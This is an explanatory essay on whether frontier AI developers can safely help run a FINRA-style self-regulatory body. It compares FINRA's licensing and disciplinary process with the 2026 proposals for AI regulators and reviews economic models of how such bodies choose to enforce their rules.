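# Can AI developers safely sit inside the bodies that license and discipline them?

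## How a self-regulatory body licenses and disciplines its members

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, run wholly or partly by an industry's members, that writes rules for them and punishes breaches. The United States has policed its stockbrokers through SROs for nearly a century. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a similar body for the companies that build the most capable AI models, with a board that mixes independent directors and industry representatives. An AI developer's employee on that board would vote on the safety rules that bind the developer, on the budget for inspecting it and perhaps on its punishment. Brokers, doctors, lawyers and nuclear operators have worked under some version of this arrangement for decades, and their experience is the best available evidence on whether developers can safely have that vote.

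A member of a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a firm or person that must obey its rules, often with a vote in its governance. The supervisor is the government agency that oversees the SRO. A supervised SRO is one whose rules and penalties that agency can review, change or overturn. A licence is legal permission to do work that is unlawful without it. If the law makes SRO membership compulsory, membership works as a licence, and expulsion puts a firm out of business. Discipline covers whatever the SRO may do to a member after a breach, from a private warning letter to expulsion. Capture means steering a regulator towards the interests of those it regulates and away from the public's. It can happen without bribery or bad faith, because officials who hear from the industry much more often than from the public can come to favour the industry.

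### Four arrangements that look alike

People use "self-regulation" for arrangements of very different force, and a good deal of the argument about AI comes from mixing them up.

| Arrangement | Example | Who makes and applies the rules | Can a firm or person stay outside and keep working? | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary trade code | Frontier Model Forum | An association of the firms | Yes | Nobody in government |
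| Supervised SRO | FINRA | A private body with industry members on its board | No | The supervisor, then the courts |
| State licensing board | A state medical board | A public board made up largely of practitioners | No | The courts and the state legislature |
| Agency that consults industry | The Securities and Exchange Commission | Government officials, after hearing comments | No | The courts and Congress |

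Most of the leading AI developers coordinate how they handle risk through an association called the Frontier Model Forum. Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student who favours a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for AI, calls it a "proto-SRO". Thomas explains in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) that it lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. A developer that dislikes a rule can therefore leave.

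A licensing board resembles an SRO in that practitioners judge other practitioners, but the board is an arm of the state, and its members hold public office while they sit on it. Google overlooks this difference when it lists the American Medical Association among private, industry-funded bodies that enforce binding rules under a government agency's veto. The association publishes a code of ethics and lobbies for doctors, but doctors don't have to join it, and it cannot stop anyone from practising. State medical boards issue, suspend and revoke licences, so any lessons about discipline from medicine have to come from them.

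### FINRA and the agency above it

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the private regulator of US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. Most of the AI proposals cite it as their model. Every brokerage firm that wants to trade must belong to it, and there is no rival body. Thomas puts the membership at more than 3,000 firms and the budget at $1.3 billion, nearly as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it. Fees on the industry fund the budget.

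FINRA's board of governors has 22 seats. Ten go to industry governors, who come from member firms, eleven to public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer or a self-regulatory organization, and one to the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with small, mid-size and large firms voting separately, and the board appoints the other governors from a list that its own nominating committee draws up. Securities firms therefore already sit inside the body that licenses and disciplines them, which is the arrangement that worries people about AI. The board's chair, whom the large firms have re-elected as a governor, is the chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, according to FINRA's announcement of the election result.

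FINRA must have industry seats on its board to be registered with the SEC. Under the U.S. Code, the SEC may register such a body only if its rules assure members "a fair representation" in choosing directors and running its affairs. The minimum for outsiders is much lower, at least one director who represents investors and companies that issue securities. FINRA's board has a public majority because of a by-law, reproduced in *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, and by-laws can change. On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026).

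The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* sets out the SEC's powers over FINRA. Most new FINRA rules need SEC approval before they take effect. The SEC has 45 days from a proposed rule's publication, with extensions, to approve it, reject it or open proceedings. If the SEC misses its deadlines, the rule counts as approved. Fee changes and FINRA's interpretations of its existing rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them on its own initiative, after public notice.

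When the SEC reviews a FINRA sanction, it may affirm, reduce or cancel it, or return the case to FINRA, but it may not increase the sanction. If FINRA closes a case without a sanction, the SEC has no sanction to review. If the SEC thinks FINRA has been too lenient, it can bring its own case against the broker or act against FINRA for failing, without a reasonable excuse, to enforce the rules. In an action against FINRA, it may censure FINRA, restrict its activities, remove its officers or directors, suspend its registration for up to a year, or revoke its registration. A member can therefore appeal a fine it thinks is too heavy, while a member of the public who thinks the fine is too light has to hope that the SEC will take one of these more drastic steps.

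### One case, from complaint to court

A FINRA case can begin with a customer's complaint that a brokerage sold her an investment it should never have offered her. It can also begin with automated surveillance of trading, an examination of the firm, an anonymous tip or information from another regulator, as FINRA's *Enforcement* explains. Staff in the examination or investigation departments first collect the facts. They can demand documents and testimony from the firm and its brokers, but people outside the membership cooperate voluntarily. FINRA engaged Paul Eckert, who teaches law, and Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, to review its enforcement work. They observe in *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program* (2026) that in many matters the file may consist entirely of material from the firm under investigation. A member can therefore first influence its own case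 through the records it keeps and how fully it hands them over.

At this point, the staff can close the matter, refer it to the Enforcement Department, or send a Cautionary Action Letter, a warning that does not appear on the firm's public record.

After a referral, the firm may ask for an introductory meeting with the lawyers on the case. When the review is nearly complete, the staff offer another meeting, where they lay out the facts they have found and the firm can dispute them before anyone recommends a charge. Eckert and Paredes want FINRA to let firms argue the merits at referral too, since staff have often reached preliminary conclusions by then. They defend this as due process, and a firm facing expulsion has a fair claim to it. But these meetings give the firm several private chances to persuade staff to reduce or drop a charge, and FINRA describes no similar meetings for the customer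 who complained.

The staff then recommend no action, a warning or formal discipline. Employees of member firms have no part in that recommendation, and FINRA's chief executive ordinarily stays out of individual cases until they are over. Eckert and Paredes recommend that the chief executive instead advise, within guardrails, on whether particular cases merit formal action and what settlement terms might suit them. Because the chief executive works under the board, this would bring the board's industry governors a step closer to charging decisions. The proposals rest on interviews and personal judgment, not on an audit of FINRA's cases.

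If the staff want formal discipline, they offer a settlement, and nearly all formal cases against firms end this way. The firm can bargain over the charges, the penalty and the wording of the settlement, which it signs without admitting or denying the findings. A separate staff office, the Office of Disciplinary Affairs, must approve the settlement. FINRA's by-laws give that power to the National Adjudicatory Council, a fifteen-member appeals body with a bare majority from outside the industry, but the council delegated it to the staff office many years ago. Eckert and Paredes ask FINRA to reconsider that delegation. Reversing it would again give people working in the industry a role in approving settlements.

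If our brokerage refuses to settle, the staff tell it what charges they propose and give it at least 30 days to argue against them in writing, which securities lawyers call the Wells process. If the staff go ahead and the Office of Disciplinary Affairs agrees, they file a public complaint with FINRA's Office of Hearing Officers. A panel of one hearing officer employed by FINRA and two industry panelists hears the case. The chief hearing officer picks the industry panelists mainly from current and former industry members of FINRA's committees and from its former governors, according to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*. The two industry panelists can therefore outvote FINRA's employee on both guilt and penalty. This is hard to reconcile with FINRA's argument, in its request for a new board, that its adjudication is independent and runs "without member involvement", as reported by Bureaucracy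 Times.

The firm can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, which can also review a case on its own initiative, and FINRA does not enforce the penalty while that appeal is pending. Any one governor, including one who works for a member firm, may then call the case up for review by the whole board. This power, which Eckert and Paredes mention only in a footnote, is the most literal form of the vote in question, because an industry employee on the board can reopen a member's punishment and help decide it, unless a conflict of interest disqualifies them.

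The firm then has 30 days to apply to the SEC for review, and from then on the penalty stays in force unless the SEC orders otherwise. This review is a real check on FINRA, at least for the accused. In a case over sales of unregistered securities, a FINRA panel fined a firm $1.5 million in 2016 and barred one man from the industry for life, and the National Adjudicatory Council upheld the result in 2018. The SEC's commissioners later found, by a 5–0 vote, that the council had applied the wrong legal standards and explained its decision poorly, The Wealth Advisor reported.

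The final appeal goes to a federal court of appeals. Eric Smith, the founder and majority owner of a brokerage business, argued there that FINRA could not discipline him because he had never registered with it. He lost on 16 June 2026, but the judges also voiced doubts about trying such cases without a jury (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). Those doubts could matter to any new body with the same design.

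### Why governments use such bodies and why critics distrust them

Defenders of self-regulation usually begin with expertise. Much of what an AI regulator would need to understand is proprietary or known only to people at the companies, and Thomas argues that government hiring rules and salaries make those people hard to recruit. A private body can pay market salaries. It can also revise its rules in months, with small changes taking effect at once, and because it is funded by fees, it doesn't have to wait each year for money from Congress. Thomas adds that a statute of this kind lets rivals agree on common standards without breaking antitrust law.

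He also reports that the SEC has compared SROs with other designs and consistently judged that their benefits outweigh the known risk of capture. That judgment deserves some weight, though less than it might seem to, because without FINRA the SEC would have to find the staff and money to police thousands of brokerages itself.

Critics argue from the same facts that the body has little reason to punish members who supply its money, its expertise and part of its board. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports two such complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it, and Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. *FINRA Governance Review*, by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, notes that what the public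 pays to trade is revenue for FINRA's members, so the board can look slow to cut it. The review calls this "the perception, if not the reality". Nell Minow, a specialist in corporate governance, said in Financial Planning's *FINRA board rife with conflicts of interest, new report finds* that an industry normally needs at least a generation to capture a government agency, but that capturing a self-regulatory system "takes five minutes". Bennett's remark is the most useful of these criticisms because he ran the department he was criticizing, and because one can check it against what firms paid and whether they offended again.

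Hearing panels would work differently in an AI body because it would be much smaller. FINRA can draw panelists from an industry of more than 3,000 firms, so it can usually find people with no stake in the firm before them. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members. Nearly any panelist still employed by a member would work for a direct competitor of the developer facing discipline, and if the panel ordered that developer to withdraw a model, some of its customers would move to the panelist's employer.

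## The bodies proposed for frontier AI in 2026

In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's best AI models, and the company temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to a new model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the demands excessive, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Informal negotiations had ended both restrictions by the end of July, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). By then the developers didn't think this way of regulating worked, and it seemed the government didn't either.

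The episode helped an idea already in circulation. Thomas had proposed a supervised SRO for AI in April. Google published its plan for a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO) in June, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own in July. Days later Bloomberg reported on a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. In September, news broke that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). All five plans take FINRA as their model, but no government agency would oversee SAFA.

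### What each design contains

Thomas's design is the fullest, and the only one that describes penalties. Membership would be compulsory for any organisation with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold. Thomas concedes that it measures the scale of training and is a poor guide to what a model can do, so he expects a capability test to replace it. He would leave that change to the supervisor, because members who set the threshold could decide who pays for compliance and who votes. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules without a vote.

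A developer that belongs to the SRO would have to get each new model through a set of safety tests before using it, even internally. SRO examiners, working separately from the staff who design the tests, would also audit how the developer chose its data, trained the model and monitored it after release. If the developer disputed a possible breach, the two sides would try to agree on a remedy. The few disputes they couldn't settle would go to a formal hearing, with appeals to the SRO's board, the supervisor and a federal court. The SRO could order extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender, but the supervisor would mostly handle suspensions of released models and large fines. A developer's employee on the board could therefore help decide a rival's appeal, but the heaviest penalties would usually come from government.

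Thomas would build the supervisor on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. The supervisor could ask the SRO for a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. Without that threat, he argues, the SRO's best strategy is to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. He does not choose the SEC because it lacks the expertise and the security clearances to judge cyber or biological threats. But CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and left it without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

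FARO is similar in outline but much less detailed. A company would become a member once it had built a frontier model. Google accepts 10²⁶ operations as the first test for this, but would let either a federal standards agency or FARO itself write the replacement. Thomas wants to keep members from setting that threshold, but under Google's plan their own body might do so. In the first phase, a developer would attest before each major release that it had followed its own published safety framework, and outside auditors would check its compliance once a year. The auditors would therefore be applying a standard that the developer wrote. Google wants FARO to "enforce" safety measures but names no penalty for a developer that ignores them.

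The Standards Body that Hassabis proposes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* would start with voluntary reviews. Developers would share models that reach certain benchmark scores up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had been shown to work, models would have to pass it before being deployed in the US market. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. It would consult developers about the tests at first, and later write secret ones of its own so that nobody could train a model specifically to pass them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis does not say who would decide when the voluntary phase ends, and a developer with a weak model would have an incentive to argue that the assessment needs more work.

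Hassabis wants the rules to cover frontier models from any country. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* objects that it is unclear why foreign companies would submit to American approval, beyond the threat of losing the US market. As a partial answer, Thomas suggests that Congress could bar cloud companies and resellers from offering foreign models that the SRO has not certified. He admits that this would restrict business customers more effectively than determined individuals. For open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the supervisor would keep a register of cleared versions, and companies deploying them in the United States would be responsible for complying.

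Bessent's plan is public only through unnamed people who described it to Bloomberg. They said the new regulator would report to the SEC and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal. President Trump had not yet seen it. Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted hacking would join the AI companies in setting safety standards. This would give some of the technology's likely victims a say in the standards, which the other plans do not mention. It is not clear from the Claims Journal story which tests the regulator would run, how it would be funded or what the SEC would do.

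| | Thomas's SRO | FARO | Hassabis's Standards Body | Bessent plan | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Developers with a model at or above 10²⁶ operations; no vote for foreign firms | Developers of a frontier model; 10²⁶ operations as a first test | Covers labs whose models reach set benchmark scores | Not stated | Undecided |
| Voluntary or binding | Binding by statute | Binding, like the bodies it copies | Voluntary, later binding for the US market | Not stated | No law behind it |
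| Board | Independent majority, with elected industry governors | Independent directors and industry representatives | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Not stated | Not stated |
| Funding | Levy on providers of computing power | Industry | Mostly industry | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tests and audits | Tests before any use; audits by SRO staff | Annual outside audits; developer's attestation before release | Review up to 30 days before release | Would vet models; method not stated | Standards for outside tests and auditors; own testing undecided |
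| Sanctions | Extra tests and monitoring; fines and suspension from the supervisor | Not stated | No US release after a failed test, once binding; others not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Supervisor | New agency built from part of CAISI | Commerce, Treasury or Energy among the candidates | Federal; agency not stated | SEC | None |

The row on sanctions is the emptiest, and it matters most for discipline. FINRA can expel a brokerage, but four of these five plans do not yet specify what happens to a developer that releases a model properly and then breaks a rule.

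### Alternatives to an industry body

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three companies behind SAFA, asked for something different in June. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contains no SRO and argues that elected governments must make the rules. It appeared on 2 June, a day after the White House issued an executive order on AI security (Khan, 2026). Under the proposal, Congress would make CAISI permanent, fund it and eventually require the most capable models to undergo CAISI evaluation before public release. Outside auditors would check each large developer annually. The federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

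Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. If it missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computing power, the developer could go ahead without penalty. That weakens the evaluation, because such shortages are the most likely way for a new agency to fail. The plan would require developers to publish CAISI's findings and their own responses, so the public would know if a company ignored a warning.

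In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have the power to block or reverse a model's release, which OpenAI's proposal withholds. He bases his plan on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Either a public agency or private organisations inspected by the government could run the tests, but only the government could stop a release. It could do so only over those four dangers and with protections against political favouritism.

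Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on outside testing but disagreed on whether government alone should have the final say. Altman was also promoting a US-led international forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. In August, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, proposed putting the regulator in charge of the standards themselves. The regulator would listen to industry and independent researchers but could never lower a standard once set. The government would also have emergency power to act when a threat developed faster than the rules, subject to prompt court review.

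Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, distrusts a federal regulator for a different reason. He argues that since the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the head of almost any agency, so an AI agency would answer to the White House. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026), he proposes an independent board to write standards, with auditors to check that each developer follows them. He points out that the companies already publish safety frameworks and let some outsiders test their models, but cannot themselves supply independent proof that they did what they promised.

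Gadinis's precedent is accounting. In 1973 the profession set up an international committee to write accounting standards, which worked as a club for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 reformers separated the standard-setting board from the industry that paid for it, and its members became full-time and gave up their ties to their firms. A group of public regulators gained a veto over appointments in 2009. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. This history supports Gadinis on the value of an independent board, but it weakens the case for leaving government out, because the reforms followed pressure from the SEC.

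### How the plan lost its government supervisor

Hassabis's proposal had won praise from Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The White House was already weighing a similar idea, but Trump's advisers were divided. The administration had publicly promised deregulation, though officials privately told Axios that leaving AI entirely alone was untenable. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, said the push for government approval of models was helping Chinese competitors catch up.

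The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator. The order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The fullest public account is a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, a technology news site. In that summary, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the journalist 李 attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government acted further. Congress, busy with the November midterm elections, was also moving slowly.

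If that account is right, the companies asked for a supervisor and the administration declined, at least for now. The account relies entirely on unnamed sources, and the companies benefit from it because it blames someone else for the lack of oversight. Trump's public remarks are consistent with it, though. In mid-September he dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

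Thomas suggested a middle course, in which the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him organise industry for national security, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. Their body would send its testing guidelines to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies would buy only from companies that complied. This would require no new statute, but the president would have to be willing, and in September he was not.

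### What is known about SAFA

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal. This statement, carried by The Straits Times in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), is the strongest evidence that the project exists. Two days earlier, The Information had reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the talks began before Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

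Nearly all the more specific details come from anonymous sources. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published by The Information on 24 September, cites them for SAFA's tentative name, the plan to run it without government oversight and the hope of launching it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December, no launch, chief executive or final list of powers had become public.

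SAFA's reported tasks are to support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into working standards, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some in the group doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up.

The group had reportedly discussed several people for senior posts, including Sriram Krishnan, until recently an AI adviser to Trump, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list, so the names are better evidence of the kind of standing it wants than of who will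 run the body. Christiano's two roles suggest that it will be hard to find experts with no tie to a developer.

SAFA would set the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation. At first the group expects to leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Meta's chief executive reportedly helped stall the federal plan, and without a law SAFA could not compel the company to join. For now, SAFA looks closer to a voluntary trade code like the Frontier Model Forum than to FINRA. The same three companies founded the Forum with Microsoft. Someone who had worked with it doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up new bodies.

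Federal supervision could still return. Amodei, who heads one of SAFA's founding companies, was still asking for a law in November. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for legislation that would let the government block risky training. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*), though Trump could veto whatever they pass. On a smaller scale, the Long-Term Stock Exchange asked the SEC on 1 December to consider standards requiring annual independent examinations of companies' AI safeguards and public reports on them, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). These standards would apply only to companies listed on that exchange, so a developer could avoid them by listing elsewhere or staying private.

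### The objections, and Thomas's reply

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post quoted by The Straits Times, he objected to who writes the guardrails and whose interests they protect, rather than to guardrails themselves. Dave Karpf, who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also observes that Amodei's company is winning that competition, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, allows self-regulatory bodies a narrow role but says they cannot replace public oversight.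 Elham Tabassi, who directs the AI programme at the Brookings Institution, and two co-authors are more open to such bodies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, they argue that the model's success will depend on design choices.

Thomas answers that every regulatory scheme risks capture and that a supervised SRO has unusual means of resisting it. The supervisor can write a rule when the SRO stalls, punish a developer directly and penalise the SRO for neglecting its duty. He grants that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including industry money and salaries near $1 million a year for engineers. But he replies that Congress has never given a direct regulator all of these together, while it has repeatedly created SROs that have them. This is a reasonable defence of the body Thomas designed, but it does little to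 defend SAFA, which as reported has no supervisor.

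## When members have reason to punish one another

Thomas relies on a supervisor to keep an AI SRO strict, but he also expects developers to push for enforcement themselves, because "Members want their rivals scrutinized". Most economists who have modelled SROs are less hopeful. They find that members often gain from a lenient regulator, even when nobody on its staff is corrupt.

### What a penalty has to cost

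A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if p × F > G, where p is the chance that the regulator catches and punishes a breach, F is what the penalty costs the company, and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule. *A repeated game of self regulation* (Núñez Errázuriz, 2000) models a version of this, in which a member chooses how much fraud to commit by weighing the proceeds against the penalty times the chance of discovery. That chance rises with both the amount of fraud and the vigilance of the self-regulatory organization (SRO).

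Suppose a safety rule makes Anthropic wait 30 days before it releases a new model. The company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or about $5.5 billion every 30 days. If the wait costs 5% of that, G is about $277 million. If the chance of punishment is one in four, the penalty has to exceed about $1.1 billion to deter a breach. The 5% and the one in four are invented to give a sense of scale. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million. On these figures, Anthropic would gain more than that by cutting the wait by three hours, so the fine wouldn't deter a breach even if punishment were certain.

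The true gain could be smaller, because a company that serves fewer customers also spends less on computing and so loses less profit than revenue. It could also be larger, because customers who switch to a rival during the wait may never come back. Even if G were a tenth as large, the penalty would still have to exceed $110 million.

Penalties measured in time come much closer to what is needed. If a regulator could halt all of Anthropic's sales, six days would cost the company the same $1.1 billion. The regulator could also delay a developer's next model by ordering extra tests. If the chance of punishment were one in four, the expected penalty would have to be more than 120 days of extra delay to deter a developer from skipping a 30-day wait. Under Thomas's plan, the SRO could order extra tests on its own authority, so one of its supposedly lighter sanctions could be quite heavy. The cost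 of a delay also grows with the company's revenue, while a fine fixed by statute stays the same until lawmakers change it.

Large fines can also be hard to collect. In interviews for *Money Penalties*, a report by Congress's auditors, officials at FINRA's predecessor and at the futures industry's SRO acknowledged that they were unlikely to collect some of their fines, especially high ones for egregious or repeated violations. Some violators left the industry to avoid paying.

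### Why an SRO investigates less than customers want

The members of an SRO decide, through its board, how large p and F will be. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models what an SRO would choose if it cared only about its members' welfare. In the model, the members are agents who invest money for customers. Only the agent sees whether an investment turns out well or badly, so an agent whose investment did well can report a bad result and keep the difference.

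There are two ways to keep the agent honest. The customer can promise a success fee for reporting a good result, and a regulator can investigate some of the bad reports. An agent caught lying loses everything it made on the deal. In simplified notation, the agent reports honestly if

u(fee) ≥ (1 − p) × u(H − L)

where H and L are the good and bad outcomes, p is the share of bad reports that regulators investigate, and u is the value the agent puts on a sum of money. The left side is what honesty earns. The right side is what lying earns, multiplied by the chance of getting away with it. As p rises, the customer can offer a smaller fee.

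Members therefore have a reason to prefer few investigations. They report honestly however often the SRO investigates, because customers offer them just enough to make honesty worthwhile, but customers have to offer more when the SRO investigates less. The SRO won't usually stop investigating entirely, since customers with good alternatives would take their money elsewhere.

In *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, Van Koten and Ortmann (2014) assigned numbers to the model to test it in a laboratory. In their main version, a good investment returns 200 and a bad one 20, and one investment in four is good. Each investigation costs 10 if the SRO does it and 40 if the government does, and customers pay for it. The table shows what happens when the SRO is the only regulator. The payoffs come from the experiment, and the fees and shares of customers follow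 from its parameters.

| Bad reports the SRO investigates | Success fee needed | Customers who invest | Members' payoff | Customers' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| 32% | 83 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| 67% | 20 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

An SRO that serves its members will choose a policing rate of 32%, while customers would prefer 67%. DeMarzo and colleagues point out that control over enforcement gives members market power even if they otherwise compete. One broker can't win customers by offering stricter policing, because the SRO polices all brokers at the same rate.

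The result depends on whose interests the SRO serves. In *Demutualization and Enforcement Incentives at Self-regulatory Financial Exchanges*, Reiffen and Robe (2008) compared exchanges run for their trading members with exchanges run for outside shareholders, and concluded that those run for shareholders often have more reason to enforce their rules.

### How the threat of government enforcement changes the choice

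DeMarzo and colleagues then add a government that can investigate the same members and cares only about customers. The SRO first sets its rate of investigation, and the government sees that rate before setting its own. Customers then decide whether to invest and what fee to offer.

If the government would investigate a share g of bad reports on its own, and the SRO investigates a share s, the government's best response is to investigate the remaining g − s. In the laboratory version, g is 67%. If the SRO does nothing, the government investigates 67% of bad reports and members earn 8. If the SRO investigates 32%, the government investigates another 35%, its expensive investigations drive some customers away, and members earn 10. If the SRO investigates 67%, the government opens no cases and members earn 11. The SRO therefore chooses 67%. Members earn about a third less than they would without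 the threat of government investigation, and customers get almost twice as much.

Van Koten and Ortmann tested this on 168 participants in Prague, half playing the SRO and half the government. Towards the end of ten rounds, 50% to 60% of pairs reached an outcome the theory predicted, compared with 11% for random play. By then, nearly all the participants playing the government chose the best reply. Those playing the SRO found their choice harder, since they had to foresee how the government would respond. The experiment supports the logic of the model, but the behaviour of participants playing for about $19 each is weak evidence of how an industry's board would behave.

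The threat also works only if the government can see how often the SRO really investigates, a weakness van Koten (2018) identified in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*. If the SRO announced that it would investigate 67% of bad reports but investigated only 32%, and the government believed it and stayed out, members would earn 17 instead of 11. A sensible government expects this and investigates 67% of bad reports itself. The SRO then stops investigating altogether, because any more checks would wipe out its members' fees. Members end up with 8 and customers with 6, so both do worse than they would under an SRO that kept its word. Van Koten tested this version with 216 participants, and 75% to 85% of pairs reached this outcome in the last few rounds.

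Van Koten's fairly modest remedy is for someone in government to check that the SRO carries out the investigations it announced, and to punish it if it does not. The SEC's power to sanction FINRA for failing to enforce its rules could do this. Under SAFA's reported design, no agency would have that job. CAISI might notice a dangerous model in its own tests, but it would have no authority to find out whether SAFA had inspected the developer properly.

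### When exposing a violation hurts the regulator

An SRO that finds a violation still has to decide whether to tell anyone. Núñez examined this decision in *A model of self-regulation* (2001) and found "scant incentive to monitor quality and expose fraud".

The public can't see how hard an SRO looks for violations. It sees only the cases the SRO exposes, and these can reflect well or badly on the SRO. A strict SRO catches a larger share of violations, but it also deters some, so there are fewer to catch. If a strict SRO's members commit one violation a year and it catches 80%, while a lax SRO's members commit ten and it catches 20%, the lax SRO finds two cases a year and the strict one fewer than one. A new case should then make the public suspect that the SRO is lax. An SRO that expects this reaction has reason to hide violations, and therefore little reason to look for them. With other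 numbers, the strict SRO finds more cases, and exposing one improves its reputation.

Lima and Núñez (2015), in *Does self-regulation work?*, tested the idea on students at the University of Chile. Some played an organisation that was secretly either strict or lax and sometimes caught its members providing poor service. Others played the public and guessed which type it was. Organisations disclosed 88% of the cases they found when everyone knew that strict organisations caught more poor service, and 35% when everyone knew that lax ones did. When players did not know which type caught more, the rates were 73% and 50%, and the public's guesses followed no consistent pattern. That version is closest to real life, because outsiders rarely know what an SRO's case count means. Lima and Núñez conclude that concern for reputation may be a weak and ambiguous reason for an SRO to enforce its rules.

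Núñez's 2007 model adds bribery. If exposing fraud improves the SRO's reputation, the threat of exposure would otherwise deter members, but a member can succeed in bribing the SRO to keep quiet. A bribed SRO still provides more vigilance than having no SRO, because it can collect a bribe only if it catches the fraud.

A long relationship with customers doesn't solve the problem either. In Núñez Errázuriz's repeated game, customers cut their purchases for good once they learn of a fraud, so the SRO always does better by covering it up. The SRO may still choose to be vigilant, because less fraud means less chance of a scandal, but only if some frauds leak out despite its efforts to hide them. By making leaks more likely, a government regulator working alongside the SRO can make it stricter without ever punishing anyone, and a whistleblower might do the same.

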